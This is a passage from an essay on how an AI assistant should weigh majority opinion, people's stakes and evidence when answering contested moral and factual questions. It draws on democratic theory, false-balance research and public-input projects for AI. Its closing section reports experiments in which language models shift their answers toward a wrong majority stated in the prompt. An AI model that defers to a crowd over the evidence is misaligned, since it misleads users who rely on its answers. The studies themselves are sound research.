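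Setting out the arguments without taking a stance does more for the understanding that Hills values. A user who learns why people object to factory farming can apply the objection to eggs or leather, or reject it if they find a flaw. But the assistant still makes editorial choices, such as how to order the arguments. If the order of examples can influence which principles philosophers endorse, the order of arguments can surely influence a user. Staying neutral also gives little help to someone who has to decide soon, and it suggests that the question is open, which would be misleading if the user had asked whether slavery was wrong.

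Stating a view is the most direct response, and it is compatible with Estlund's argument, since advice isn't an order. If the assistant gives its reasons and says how confident it is, the user gets much more than pure moral testimony. Enoch's argument would even support deferring to an assistant that judged moral questions better than its users did. But it is hard to show that an assistant does, because contested moral questions have no agreed answers to test it against.

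Current evidence gives some reason to doubt that language models' moral verdicts are stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Retelling a story from another point of view, with the conflict unchanged, altered 24 percent of the verdicts, compared with 7.5 percent for trivial edits. Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it altered 23 percent. When the models received the story without an instruction to judge it, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38 to 9 percent. Newer models may be steadier, but a developer should check this before letting a model give moral verdicts to millions of people.

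Steadier verdicts wouldn't settle the matter either, because a model can become more consistent without becoming a better judge. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding it for moral arguments that it rated highly itself. Its ratings of arguments agreed fairly well with people's. After training, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous cases 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent. But it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44 percent of the time, compared with 45), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. This also weakens the case for setting out arguments, because a model can learn to write arguments that people find convincing without learning which conclusions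 are right.

For contested questions like whether to eat meat, setting out the arguments is the best default, because users can examine them instead of having to trust the assistant's judgment. The assistant should still state a view where the arguments are clear and have survived serious challenge, as the arguments against slavery have, even in places where most people disagree. On meat, it can help a user decide without endorsing either side by asking how likely they think it is that eating meat is gravely wrong and how much they would miss it. Under the assumptions in Harry's example, a user who says 20 percent has a good reason to give up factory-farmed chicken, and one who says 1 percent doesn't.

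## Giving more weight to the people a question affects

A poll about eating meat counts a slaughterhouse worker the same as someone who eats meat once a month, and it doesn't count the animals at all. A developer who rejects head counts might therefore want an assistant to give more weight to those with the most at stake.

Political theorists have debated a similar idea about voting. Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition that people without a say in the decisions that shape their lives are subject to forces they can barely control.

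The principle is hard to apply. Goodin (2007) argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that whom a decision affects depends on its outcome, which depends on who votes. If a town votes on which of two sites to use for a rubbish dump, only the neighbours of the chosen site will have to live with it, and nobody knows which neighbours until the votes are counted. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Followed strictly, that would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. Giving a vote to everyone a law binds would also include people in other countries, because some laws bind foreigners.

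### Votes in proportion to stakes

If nearly everyone has an equal vote, people with almost nothing at stake can outvote those with a great deal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. They measure a stake by how much the decision affects someone's chance of flourishing, so strong feelings alone don't give someone a larger stake.

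Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on whether its airport may open at night. Cheaper flights would improve the lives of 900 residents by 1 point each. The other 100 live under the flight path and would lose 20 points each from broken sleep. Assume everyone votes for their own interests. If all votes count equally, night flights win by 900 to 100, and the town loses 1,100 points overall. If each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, night flights lose by 2,000 to 900.

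Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version of this result. Let *I*(*x*) be how well option *x* serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that can give priority to people who are badly off. If *f* is the square root, for example, a fall from 16 to 9 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 81. Each person's vote between *x* and *y* then has a weight of

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|.

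If everyone votes for their own interests, the votes for *x* minus the votes for *y* equal the total of *f*(*I*(*x*)) across the population minus the total of *f*(*I*(*y*)). The option with the higher total therefore always wins. This also prevents a problem with equal votes, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a town that could measure stakes this precisely would still need a vote, because stakes show how much an option matters to people but not which option they prefer. For example, some residents under the flight path may work at the airport and want the extra shifts.

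In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby compare this proposal with one from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, under which everyone gets the same total voting power and spreads it over decisions as they like. A resident could use most of a year's votes on the airport and have few left for the schools. This scheme discourages people from exaggerating their stakes, but someone threatened by many decisions would soon run out of votes.

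These rules are not methods for finding out what is true. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that letting a majority choose what an individual should believe would violate democracy, properly understood. Like Estlund, they deny that knowing more entitles anyone to more formal power, but they allow an exception where all the voters want the same thing and differ only in how well informed they are. An assistant estimating whether a claim is true is in much the same position as those voters, so it should weight opinions by competence and consider a person's stake only if it makes them more or less competent to judge the claim.

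### Being heard, knowing more and being right

Someone who wants an assistant to favour affected people may mean that they have a right to be heard, that they know things others don't, or that their conclusions are more likely to be true. The airport example shows that one of these claims can be true without the others. The residents under the flight path have a right to be heard because they would bear the loss, even if they have misjudged how loud the planes would be. If planes already wake them at five in the morning, they also know how that affects their working week. But whether the airport should open at night also depends on jobs and fares, which they have no special knowledge of.

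The claim about knowledge is the main subject of *standpoint theory*. In 1983, the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted Marx's ideas about workers to argue that women's work can reveal features of society that men in power tend to miss. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white households as "outsiders within". These women had to understand their employers to keep their jobs, while their employers needed to know very little about them.

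Most standpoint theorists reject the idea that being oppressed automatically makes people right, which can't be correct because people in the same position disagree with one another. They distinguish a social position, which a person has already, from a standpoint, which people achieve by comparing their experiences and thinking critically about them. In the 1970s, for example, American women who met to discuss unwanted advances at work found that what each had taken for a private misfortune was a pattern, and began to call it sexual harassment. The advantage is also limited to certain subjects. Someone who cleans an office may learn a lot about how its managers treat cleaners without learning anything about its accounts.

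Even when affected people know something important, others may not believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker who criticised Zagzebski's argument) discusses this in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers *testimonial injustice* when prejudice about who they are leads a listener to give them less credibility than they deserve. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence plainly supports his account.

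This kind of prejudice makes listeners less accurate as well as unfair. If a witness is right 90 percent of the time, a listener should multiply the odds that their claim is true by 9. A prejudiced listener who treats the witness as right only 60 percent of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. Correcting the prejudice means returning to 9, and it would be another mistake to use 20 because the witness has suffered.

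An assistant could pick up such prejudices from its training text. Patients with chronic fatigue syndrome said for years that programmes of steadily increasing exercise made them worse, while British guidelines recommended those programmes. The guidelines dropped the recommendation in 2021, though some specialists still defend the programmes. An assistant that had learned only from the older medical literature would have underrated patients' reports. But a patient's report of feeling worse after exercise is much better evidence about that patient than about patients in general, because people who recovered may have stopped posting in patient groups.

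A serious objection to the claim that affected people are more likely to be right is that a stake can bias judgment. In a 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of participants negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Everyone read the same case file, but some pairs learned their roles before reading it and others afterwards. Among pairs who learned their roles first, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. The two sides in those pairs also differed far more in their guesses about what a judge would award. Knowing their side while they read was enough to change how people interpreted the evidence.

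An assistant can allow for someone's interests if it knows how they are likely to affect what that person says. Suppose a slaughterhouse worker knows whether the stunning equipment often fails, but could lose their job for reporting failures. They report failures 60 percent of the time if the equipment often fails, and 5 percent of the time if it doesn't. A report of failures then multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. A statement that the equipment works well multiplies the odds that it does by only 0.95 / 0.4, or about 2.4. The worker has the same stake and knowledge in both cases, but what they say against their own interest is much stronger evidence.

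### Animals, future people and disputes over who is affected

Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive their rule from the more basic principle that everyone's *interests* should be represented in proportion to their stakes. Competent adults can represent themselves. Young children, future generations and perhaps animals need trustees, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would choose whoever is most likely to judge those interests correctly. Parents know a lot about their children's daily needs but have no special insight into the children's long-term political interests, so they shouldn't get extra votes.

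Hens can't give opinions, but an assistant discussing meat can report evidence of what they want. For example, experimenters have found that hens will push through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying. Such evidence is a better guide to hens' interests than the number of people who speak on their behalf, but it doesn't show how much those interests should count. The result depends mostly on who chooses that weight, because people kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Even a small weight for each bird could outweigh every human interest in eating them, while a weight of zero would leave them out altogether.

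Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that our decisions can't affect people who live several generations from now. A well-known argument for this is that large policies change who meets whom, and so who is born. People alive in 2300 would never have existed if we had chosen differently, so our choice can't have made them worse off, as long as their lives are worth living. Tännsjö welcomes this conclusion because it means that holding votes without future people doesn't violate the all-affected principle. The conclusion seems too convenient to me. If we bury nuclear waste in leaky barrels, we seem to wrong whoever it poisons, even if we can't say who they will be.

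Sometimes people disagree about who is affected. Many opponents of abortion believe that the fetus has more at stake than anyone, while many supporters of abortion rights believe that an early fetus has no interests. An assistant can't weight opinions by stake until it has taken a side on this. Similarly, some people thought same-sex marriage affected only the couples, while others thought it changed an institution that belonged to everybody. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, so their rule can't settle disputes about justice neutrally.

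Members of an affected group also disagree with each other. Some disabled people oppose assisted dying because they fear pressure to end their lives, and others want the choice. An assistant that reports a single "view of disabled people" misleads its users about what disabled people believe.

### Public input to AI systems

Several research teams and companies have let members of the public influence AI systems. An early project, *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), came closest to stake-weighting. It dealt with software that labels online comments as toxic. Such software usually learns from the majority label that paid annotators give each comment. Jury learning lets a moderator choose which groups get seats on a jury, and how many. Women and Black people might get more seats, for example, because they are common targets of harassment. The system predicts how individual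 annotators would judge a comment, draws many juries with the chosen make-up and combines their predicted verdicts.

When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the original data implied. Their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications. The experiment shows that the choice of whom to count matters a good deal, but it doesn't show that the new labels were better. Group membership is also only a rough sign of who has a stake in a question, although moderators can vary the jury by topic, for example by giving religious groups more seats when a comment is about religion.

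In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think. Polis identified two groups whose members tended to vote alike, though the two groups agreed with each other on most statements.

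The organisers ranked statements by *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies together the shares of each group that agree. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other has 200. If 90 percent of the larger group and 20 percent of the smaller group support a statement, it has 76 percent support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 60 percent support in each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher. This protects the smaller group whatever its size, but it protects people who vote differently, whether or not they have more at stake.

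The result was a constitution of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped in substance with Anthropic's own 58. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version. In tests, it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and was about equally capable. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to Claude 3's constitution. So a general sample produced a rule to benefit a minority without giving that minority extra votes.

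In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with around a third in the United States. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains, each person ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of a model that applied the Model Spec. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for preferences that participants shared and turned the disagreements into proposals, and staff decided which to adopt. Participants didn't get to check the final proposals.

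According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI adopted a change clarifying that the model may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass targeting. Concern for the people affected can justify overruling many participants, since tailored propaganda would mostly reach people who had never taken the survey.

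The same participants also rated what a good answer to each prompt should do, from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this". *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) combined the ratings by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average scores 6 × 2 = 12 points, while one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10 scores 10, nearly as much. Strength of feeling therefore affects the score far more than the number of raters does, but people can feel strongly about questions that don't affect them. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, and a woman in a polygynous marriage there would have had no more influence than anyone else who felt as strongly.

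Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, with up to four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt. They acknowledge that this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. The project produced a public dataset and a way to score models, but no new rules for them.

In March 2026 Anthropic published the results of its largest exercise, in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described what they wanted from AI and what they feared. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The study was qualitative, so it produced no votes to combine, and its participants were users who had accepted an invitation. It therefore left out people who are affected by AI but don't use Claude, such as a translator who has lost work to AI and isn't a user. Anthropic says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses such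 findings to change Claude's behaviour, but it doesn't list there which changes came from these interviews.

PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that AI companies have also sought advice from religious leaders. A leader may speak for millions of members, but that doesn't show how many of them agree with a teaching or how it affects them. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Equal weights would make this average a head count, and weights based on stakes would require somebody to decide how much a chicken or a fetus has to lose.

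### What a stake can change in an answer

A person's stake in a claim should affect an assistant's confidence in it only as evidence of that person's knowledge or bias. Tobacco farmers have more at stake than most people in whether smoking causes cancer, and an assistant should tell them that it does as plainly as it would tell anyone else. But if a user asks how a new benefit rule works in practice, the assistant should give claimants' reports considerable weight, because claimants see what happens when they apply.

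How a question affects people matters most clearly when the assistant decides what to include. An answer about night flights is incomplete if it omits the people under the flight path, even if they are a tenth of the town and few of them have written about it. The same goes for animals in an answer about meat. The assistant should describe how a decision would affect each group and report any first-hand accounts it can find, along with any disagreement within the group. It should do the same for people on every side, including the farmers and slaughterhouse workers who would lose their income if people stopped eating meat.

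Stakes can also affect whether the assistant takes a stance, but they shouldn't determine which side it takes. In Harry's choice between meat and a vegetarian dish, the animal's interests explained the 100-point penalty for a mistake, but they didn't change his 20 percent credence that eating meat is gravely wrong. The more other people stand to lose if an assistant is wrong, the surer it should be before it endorses a course of action. It has less reason to try to change someone's mind about a belief that mainly affects that person, as many private religious beliefs do. But if the same person asks whether to refuse a blood transfusion for their child, the risk to the child is a strong reason for the assistant to say clearly what refusing could do.

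## Dividing the space in an answer among views

Besides leaving out affected people, an answer can give a view more space than it deserves. Journalists have much longer experience with this mistake than AI developers do.

### False balance in the news

The best-documented case of false balance is American newspaper coverage of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that discussed whether humans were contributing to it, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35 percent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, the coverage closest to what scientists thought. About 6 percent emphasised doubts, and another 6 percent mentioned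 only the human contribution.

Coverage became more balanced as the scientific case grew stronger. In 1988 and 1989 most articles emphasised the human contribution. Equal treatment became common from 1990, after the issue had become more political and a small group of sceptics had begun speaking to the press. A plan that leaked in 1998 from an industry group opposed to climate policy proposed spending $600,000 on media relations and measuring success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. If an assistant set space by how often a view appears in the news, a campaign like this could buy space in its answers.

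Boykoff and Boykoff also found that 78 percent of articles on what to do about warming gave roughly equal attention to cautious and urgent measures, and they called this bias too. *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they conflated scientific findings with judgments about what ought to be done. That seems right. Climate scientists can show that emissions warm the planet, but the choice between mandatory and voluntary limits also depends on what each would cost and who should pay. The objection doesn't affect the 53 percent figure, but it means an answer about climate change may need to divide its space differently for causes and policies.

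British broadcasters work under a standard called *due impartiality*. The regulator, Ofcom, explains that "due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time. The BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) examined how well the BBC applied this standard. The geneticist Steve Jones wrote the main assessment, and a team from Imperial College London reviewed about 9,000 items of news and factual programming. Jones praised the BBC's science output overall but said, as Chemistry World reports, that an "over-rigid" application of the guidelines sometimes gave "undue attention to marginal opinion". Carbon Brief's *A quick audit of due weight in the BBC’s coverage* quotes his description of the climate coverage as a "microcosm of false balance".

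The BBC found this hard to fix. Jones complained in 2014 that it was still making the same mistakes, according to *BBC News sticking two fingers up to management* (Ponsford, 2014). In 2018 a local BBC station arranged a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) describes that broadcast and a case from the 2019 general election, when the Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals. This was a factual claim, though made in a political dispute. The BBC's main television bulletin set it beside Labour's rebuttal, while the fact-checkers on its website concluded that the 40 hospitals were not being built.

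Part of the difficulty is that "due" doesn't specify how much space a view should get. In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy said that even people who believe the Earth is flat should expect the BBC to represent their views "appropriately", which could mean anything from a weekly programme to no coverage.

### What readers infer from balance

Even careful people can be misled by false balance. Terzian argues that a respected outlet provides evidence that someone is credible by giving them a platform, and evidence that a question is open by staging a debate on it. A listener who can't judge climate science has little other evidence to use. Arguing against the guest on air doesn't fully cancel this evidence, because the outlet still chose to invite them.

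If the user brings up a view first, the space an assistant gives it is a weaker sign that the assistant takes it seriously. If someone asks what flat-earthers believe, a long explanation only reflects their request. But if they ask how old the Earth is and get a paragraph on the view that it is 6,000 years old, they can reasonably conclude that the assistant considers that view a serious contender.

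Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether giving people exact figures for what experts think would prevent this. In one experiment, 393 Americans each read one of four statements about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two of the statements had strong support. For example, 93 percent of the economists agreed and 2 percent disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. The economists were divided on the other two, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38 percent agreed and 36 percent disagreed). Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side.

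On the statements with strong support, reading the two comments made people think the economists agreed less, and made them less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. The effect was modest, but these participants could see the exact percentages, which readers of a news story often can't. Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which suggests that paying close attention to the comments may strengthen it.

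If one comment from each side misleads people, one remedy is to show more comments from the side with more support. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 students at German universities. The students read about a vaccine for an invented disease and then watched a mock television debate with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, or five advocates and one denier. Watching the debate made the students less willing to be vaccinated. Outnumbering the deniers didn't reliably reduce this effect, even in the third experiment, in which every guest spoke. A rebuttal from the advocates generally reduced it. A warning beforehand that balanced debates can mislead also reduced it, but the benefits were small and didn't appear on every measure.

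The third experiment divided the same arguments among different numbers of speakers. It suggests that a drafter should worry less about a weak argument's share of an answer than about whether the answer replies to it. But the experiment didn't vary how much was said in total, so it doesn't show that cutting a weak view from 150 words to 50 would make no difference.

Telling readers directly how far experts agree also helps. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that contrarian views lowered people's estimates of the expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared alongside them. A statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight readers gave to the contrarians, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. In an experiment reported in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, information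 about the consensus protected readers against falsely balanced articles better than anything else the researchers tried. Koehler's participants had such information and still underestimated the agreement, so providing it probably reduces the distortion without removing it.

Learning what experts think changes people's estimates of expert agreement much more than it changes their own beliefs about the subject. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) describes an experiment with 10,527 people. Their average guess beforehand was that 85 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Some then read that the figure is 97 percent, while a control group read a different message. The consensus message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. But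 it raised people's own belief that climate change is happening by only 0.06 standard deviations, and their belief that humans are causing it by 0.10. It had no clear direct effect on support for public action.

The message did not backfire with right-leaning participants or people who distrusted climate scientists. These groups corrected their estimates more than others did, mostly because they started further from the true figure. The participants were not a representative sample, and 68 percent had a university degree, so the effects might be somewhat larger among the general public.

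An assistant should report that experts agree when they do, because this is true and relevant, but it should not treat their agreement as a substitute for the evidence. A user who doubts that humans are warming the planet also needs to hear how scientists know that the extra carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuels.

### Wikipedia's due-weight rule

Wikipedia's rule is more explicit than the BBC's. An article should cover the significant views that reliable sources have published, and give each one space in proportion to its prominence in those sources. How common a view is among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't count. Views held by tiny minorities generally get no space in an article on a broad subject, so the article on the Earth doesn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth. Such a view can have its own article if that article makes clear what most sources say.

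Wikipedia's rule allots space by how prominent a view is, not by whether it is true. Jimmy Wales, one of the site's founders, wrote in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in Wikipedia even if it is true and you can prove it. Applied in 1984, the rule might have excluded the discovery that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. The policy makes sense for volunteers who can't judge new science, but an assistant that can assess the evidence needs it less.

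Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other founder, thinks the rule has made the encyclopedia partisan. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable, so editors who judge reliability first have already taken sides. One of his examples is the article on Yahweh, which describes him as an ancient god of weather and war who headed a pantheon. Sanger calls this the view of secular scholars and complains that the article ignores religious scholars who reject it. The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia's neutrality?* makes a similar complaint about a table of source ratings that Wikipedia introduced in 2018.

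The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, replies that a source's ideology doesn't determine its reliability. A writer who accepts that unicorns aren't real, whether glad or sorry about it, is a better source than one who says they are.

This reply works when editors can check a source by something other than its conclusions, such as whether a newspaper corrects its errors or whether a quotation matches the original document. Otherwise the reply is circular, because editors would reject a source for contradicting the sources they already trust. Sanger's objection is therefore strongest on religious questions, where no such check settles who is right. An assistant can handle the Yahweh case by attributing each view. It can say that most academic historians think the early Israelites worshipped several gods, and that many traditional Jews and Christians believe Yahweh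 is the one God who created the world.

Sanger proposes that articles shouldn't take sides on divisive topics, even if one side dominates academia. An article on human evolution would then have to leave open whether humans evolved.

*An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia's community banned Sanger in June 2026 and that other editors accused him of canvassing 90,000 followers on X to support a project on intellectual diversity. The ban has no bearing on whether Sanger is right about sources. But whoever can summon the most supporters shouldn't decide what an article covers, which is why Wikipedia ignores a view's popularity among its editors and why a rule against canvassing makes sense.

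### Three ways to divide 300 words

*A dangerous balancing act* quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger's advice that science coverage should apportion weight "according to the balance of evidence". This is sound as a guide to emphasis, but it works badly as a rule for word counts, and so do the alternatives. A 300-word answer on whether humans evolved shows the problem. The answer could give creationism a share of the words equal to its share of the American public, of scientists, or of the evidence (using an illustrative ratio of 99 to 1 for evolution), and give evolution the rest.

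| Basis | Words for evolution | Words for creationism |
|---|---|---|
| Popular share (17 percent creationist in Pew's survey) | 249 | 51 |
| Scientists' share (2 percent don't accept evolution) | 294 | 6 |
| Evidential support (99 to 1) | 297 | 3 |

An answer can present the case for creationism in 51 words: "Some people believe that God created humans in their present form, as a literal reading of Genesis suggests. They argue that living things are too complex to have evolved without a designer, that the fossil record has gaps, and that nobody has ever watched one kind of animal turn into another." The passage contains three arguments and no replies, so it could easily leave a reader thinking that the question is open. Because 47 percent of Americans think God guided or allowed evolution, dividing the space by popularity would also give that view 141 of the 249 words on evolution. That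 would be an odd use of the space, since biology can't test whether God was involved.

The six-word sentence "A few scientists reject human evolution" is accurate, and it is about as much as most people need if they ask only whether humans evolved. It doesn't help someone who grew up with creationism and wants to know what is wrong with it.

The probability that a view is true doesn't measure how much explanation a reader needs. If a 300-word answer were divided in proportion to the evidence, and the evidence favoured evolution by 99 to 1, creationism would get three words. At a more realistic 9,999 to 1, it would get three hundredths of a word.

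All three divisions also fail to distinguish words *about* a view from words *for* it. An answer could include 100 words on creationism, most of them explaining why gaps in the fossil record don't support it.

A better division depends on what the user asked. If they ask only whether humans evolved, nearly all 300 words can cover the evidence from fossils, genes and dating, with a sentence on how widely scientists agree. If they add that their church teaches otherwise, the assistant might use 20 words to say that humans did evolve, 130 on the evidence, 70 on the main creationist arguments and the replies to them, and 80 on how other religious people have reconciled evolution with Genesis. If they ask why so many Americans reject evolution, most of the answer should describe what creationists believe and why. The assistant's confidence that humans evolved is the same in all three answers.

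### Equal room for arguments about meat

A proportional rule works even worse for the question of whether eating meat is wrong. If 95 percent of people think it is permissible, dividing 300 words by popularity gives their view 285 and leaves 15 for all the others. That is enough to say "Farming makes animals suffer, and most people could eat well without meat, so it's wrong," but not to explain why a hen's suffering should count or whether the objection applies to a cow that has had a good life. The 285 words would probably include a lot of padding, since most people who eat meat have never had to defend it. Dividing the space by philosophers' opinions would make the shares almost equal, but only because philosophers happen to be split, and the evidence doesn't supply a ratio.

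The number of people who accept an argument doesn't determine how strong it is or how long it takes to explain. On a moral question, the best arguments on each side may therefore deserve equal space, however many people accept them. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, thinks that giving equal weight to both sides' most compelling arguments is a good check on bias for political and social questions but causes problems when applied to science. Koehler's results fit this view, since paired comments did little to distort people's impressions when experts really were divided.

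Views can get equal room without getting equal word counts. Boykoff and Boykoff point out that new ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time can favour the status quo. If the case against factory farming takes 170 words to state clearly and the case for it takes 130, the split is fair if each side gets its best arguments and the best replies. There may also be more than two sides, because some people would allow meat only from animals that lived well.

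Factual claims within a moral dispute don't deserve equal room. If a defender of factory farming says that hens can't feel pain, the assistant should say that the evidence is against it. Some moral positions, such as the defense of slavery, also lack arguments strong enough to earn equal room.

### A procedure for drafters

A drafter can ask an assistant to take three decisions in order.

1. Decide confidence from the evidence. The assistant should break the question into separate claims and judge how probable each one is, relying on competent and reasonably independent experts where it can't judge for itself. Something has gone wrong if the answer hedges without naming any gap in the evidence, or calls a finding "controversial" when only the public disputes it. It has also gone wrong if the answer presents a moral conclusion as something research has established.

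2. Set the space by what this reader needs to understand the dispute. A view earns a place if the user asked about it, if they have probably heard it, or if it has good arguments. Adherents should be able to recognise their own position in the description, and a weak argument shouldn't appear without a reply. Developers can look for false balance by asking test readers how many experts they think accept the claim, much as Koehler did. If readers of an answer on human evolution guess 60 percent, the answer needs rewriting, even if every sentence in it is true.

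3. Report the head count where it is relevant. It is relevant if the user asks for it, if they have to make a decision with other people, or if it explains something else they want to know, such as why a school board keeps arguing about biology lessons. A bad sign is a figure that comes just before the conclusion as though it were a reason for it. Others are a figure with no year, population or question wording, and a count of a religion's members in place of a count of believers.

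Suppose a pregnant user asks whether paracetamol causes autism. In September 2025 President Trump warned pregnant women against the drug, and *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 medical review, found that news coverage treated the warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. At the first step, the assistant would conclude that the best evidence doesn't show that paracetamol causes autism. At the second, it would give the warning a few sentences, because the user has probably heard it, and explain why most specialists disagree. The rest of the answer would cover what she needs to know to decide whether to take the drug, including the risks of leaving a high fever untreated. The assistant would leave out how many Americans believe the warning, because that figure wouldn't help her.

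## Testing whether a model is swayed by numbers

An assistant whose rules require it to base its confidence on the evidence may still defer to the majority when a user mentions that most people disagree. Developers can find out whether it does only by experiment.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was an early test for popular falsehoods that models had absorbed in training. It used 817 questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model answered 58 percent truthfully, compared with 94 percent for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they imitated human writing, including its mistakes, more closely.

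Later training raised the scores, and the test has since become less useful. Its questions have circulated online for years, and in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a simple decision procedure could score nearly 80 percent on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. A model can also correctly answer that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, because many web pages debunk the idea, and still adopt the majority view on a claim that wasn't in its training data. More recent experiments therefore state the majority view in the prompt.

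### Who agrees, and how many

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many went along with the actors. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted this experiment for six current models. Each model chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence, a hundred times alone and a hundred times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked a rival word.

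When the rival was a word the model sometimes produced unprompted, one other participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the rival word meant something quite different, even ten participants had no effect. So these models use a crowd mostly as a tie-breaker, which is fairly reasonable when several words would fit. But a model may also find both sides of a contested claim plausible, and a stated majority could then affect its answer a lot. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models adopt another source's error more often when it matches an answer they already consider likely.

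The effect hardly grew when the number of participants rose from five to ten. That would make sense if the participants shared their errors, since each additional person would then add little new information, but the prompt did not describe them as having influenced one another.

Whether small models follow a wrong answer can depend largely on whether the majority gives it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed models among seven other participants who gave a wrong answer, then replaced some of them with allies who gave the right one. The smallest models followed the wrong answer 28 percent of the time with no allies and 25 percent with two, but only 3.5 percent with four. Large models followed it 7 percent of the time with no allies, and less with each ally added. Crowds also seem to do more harm than good. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), unanimous wrong participants pushed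 models away from right answers much more than unanimous right participants pushed them away from wrong answers.

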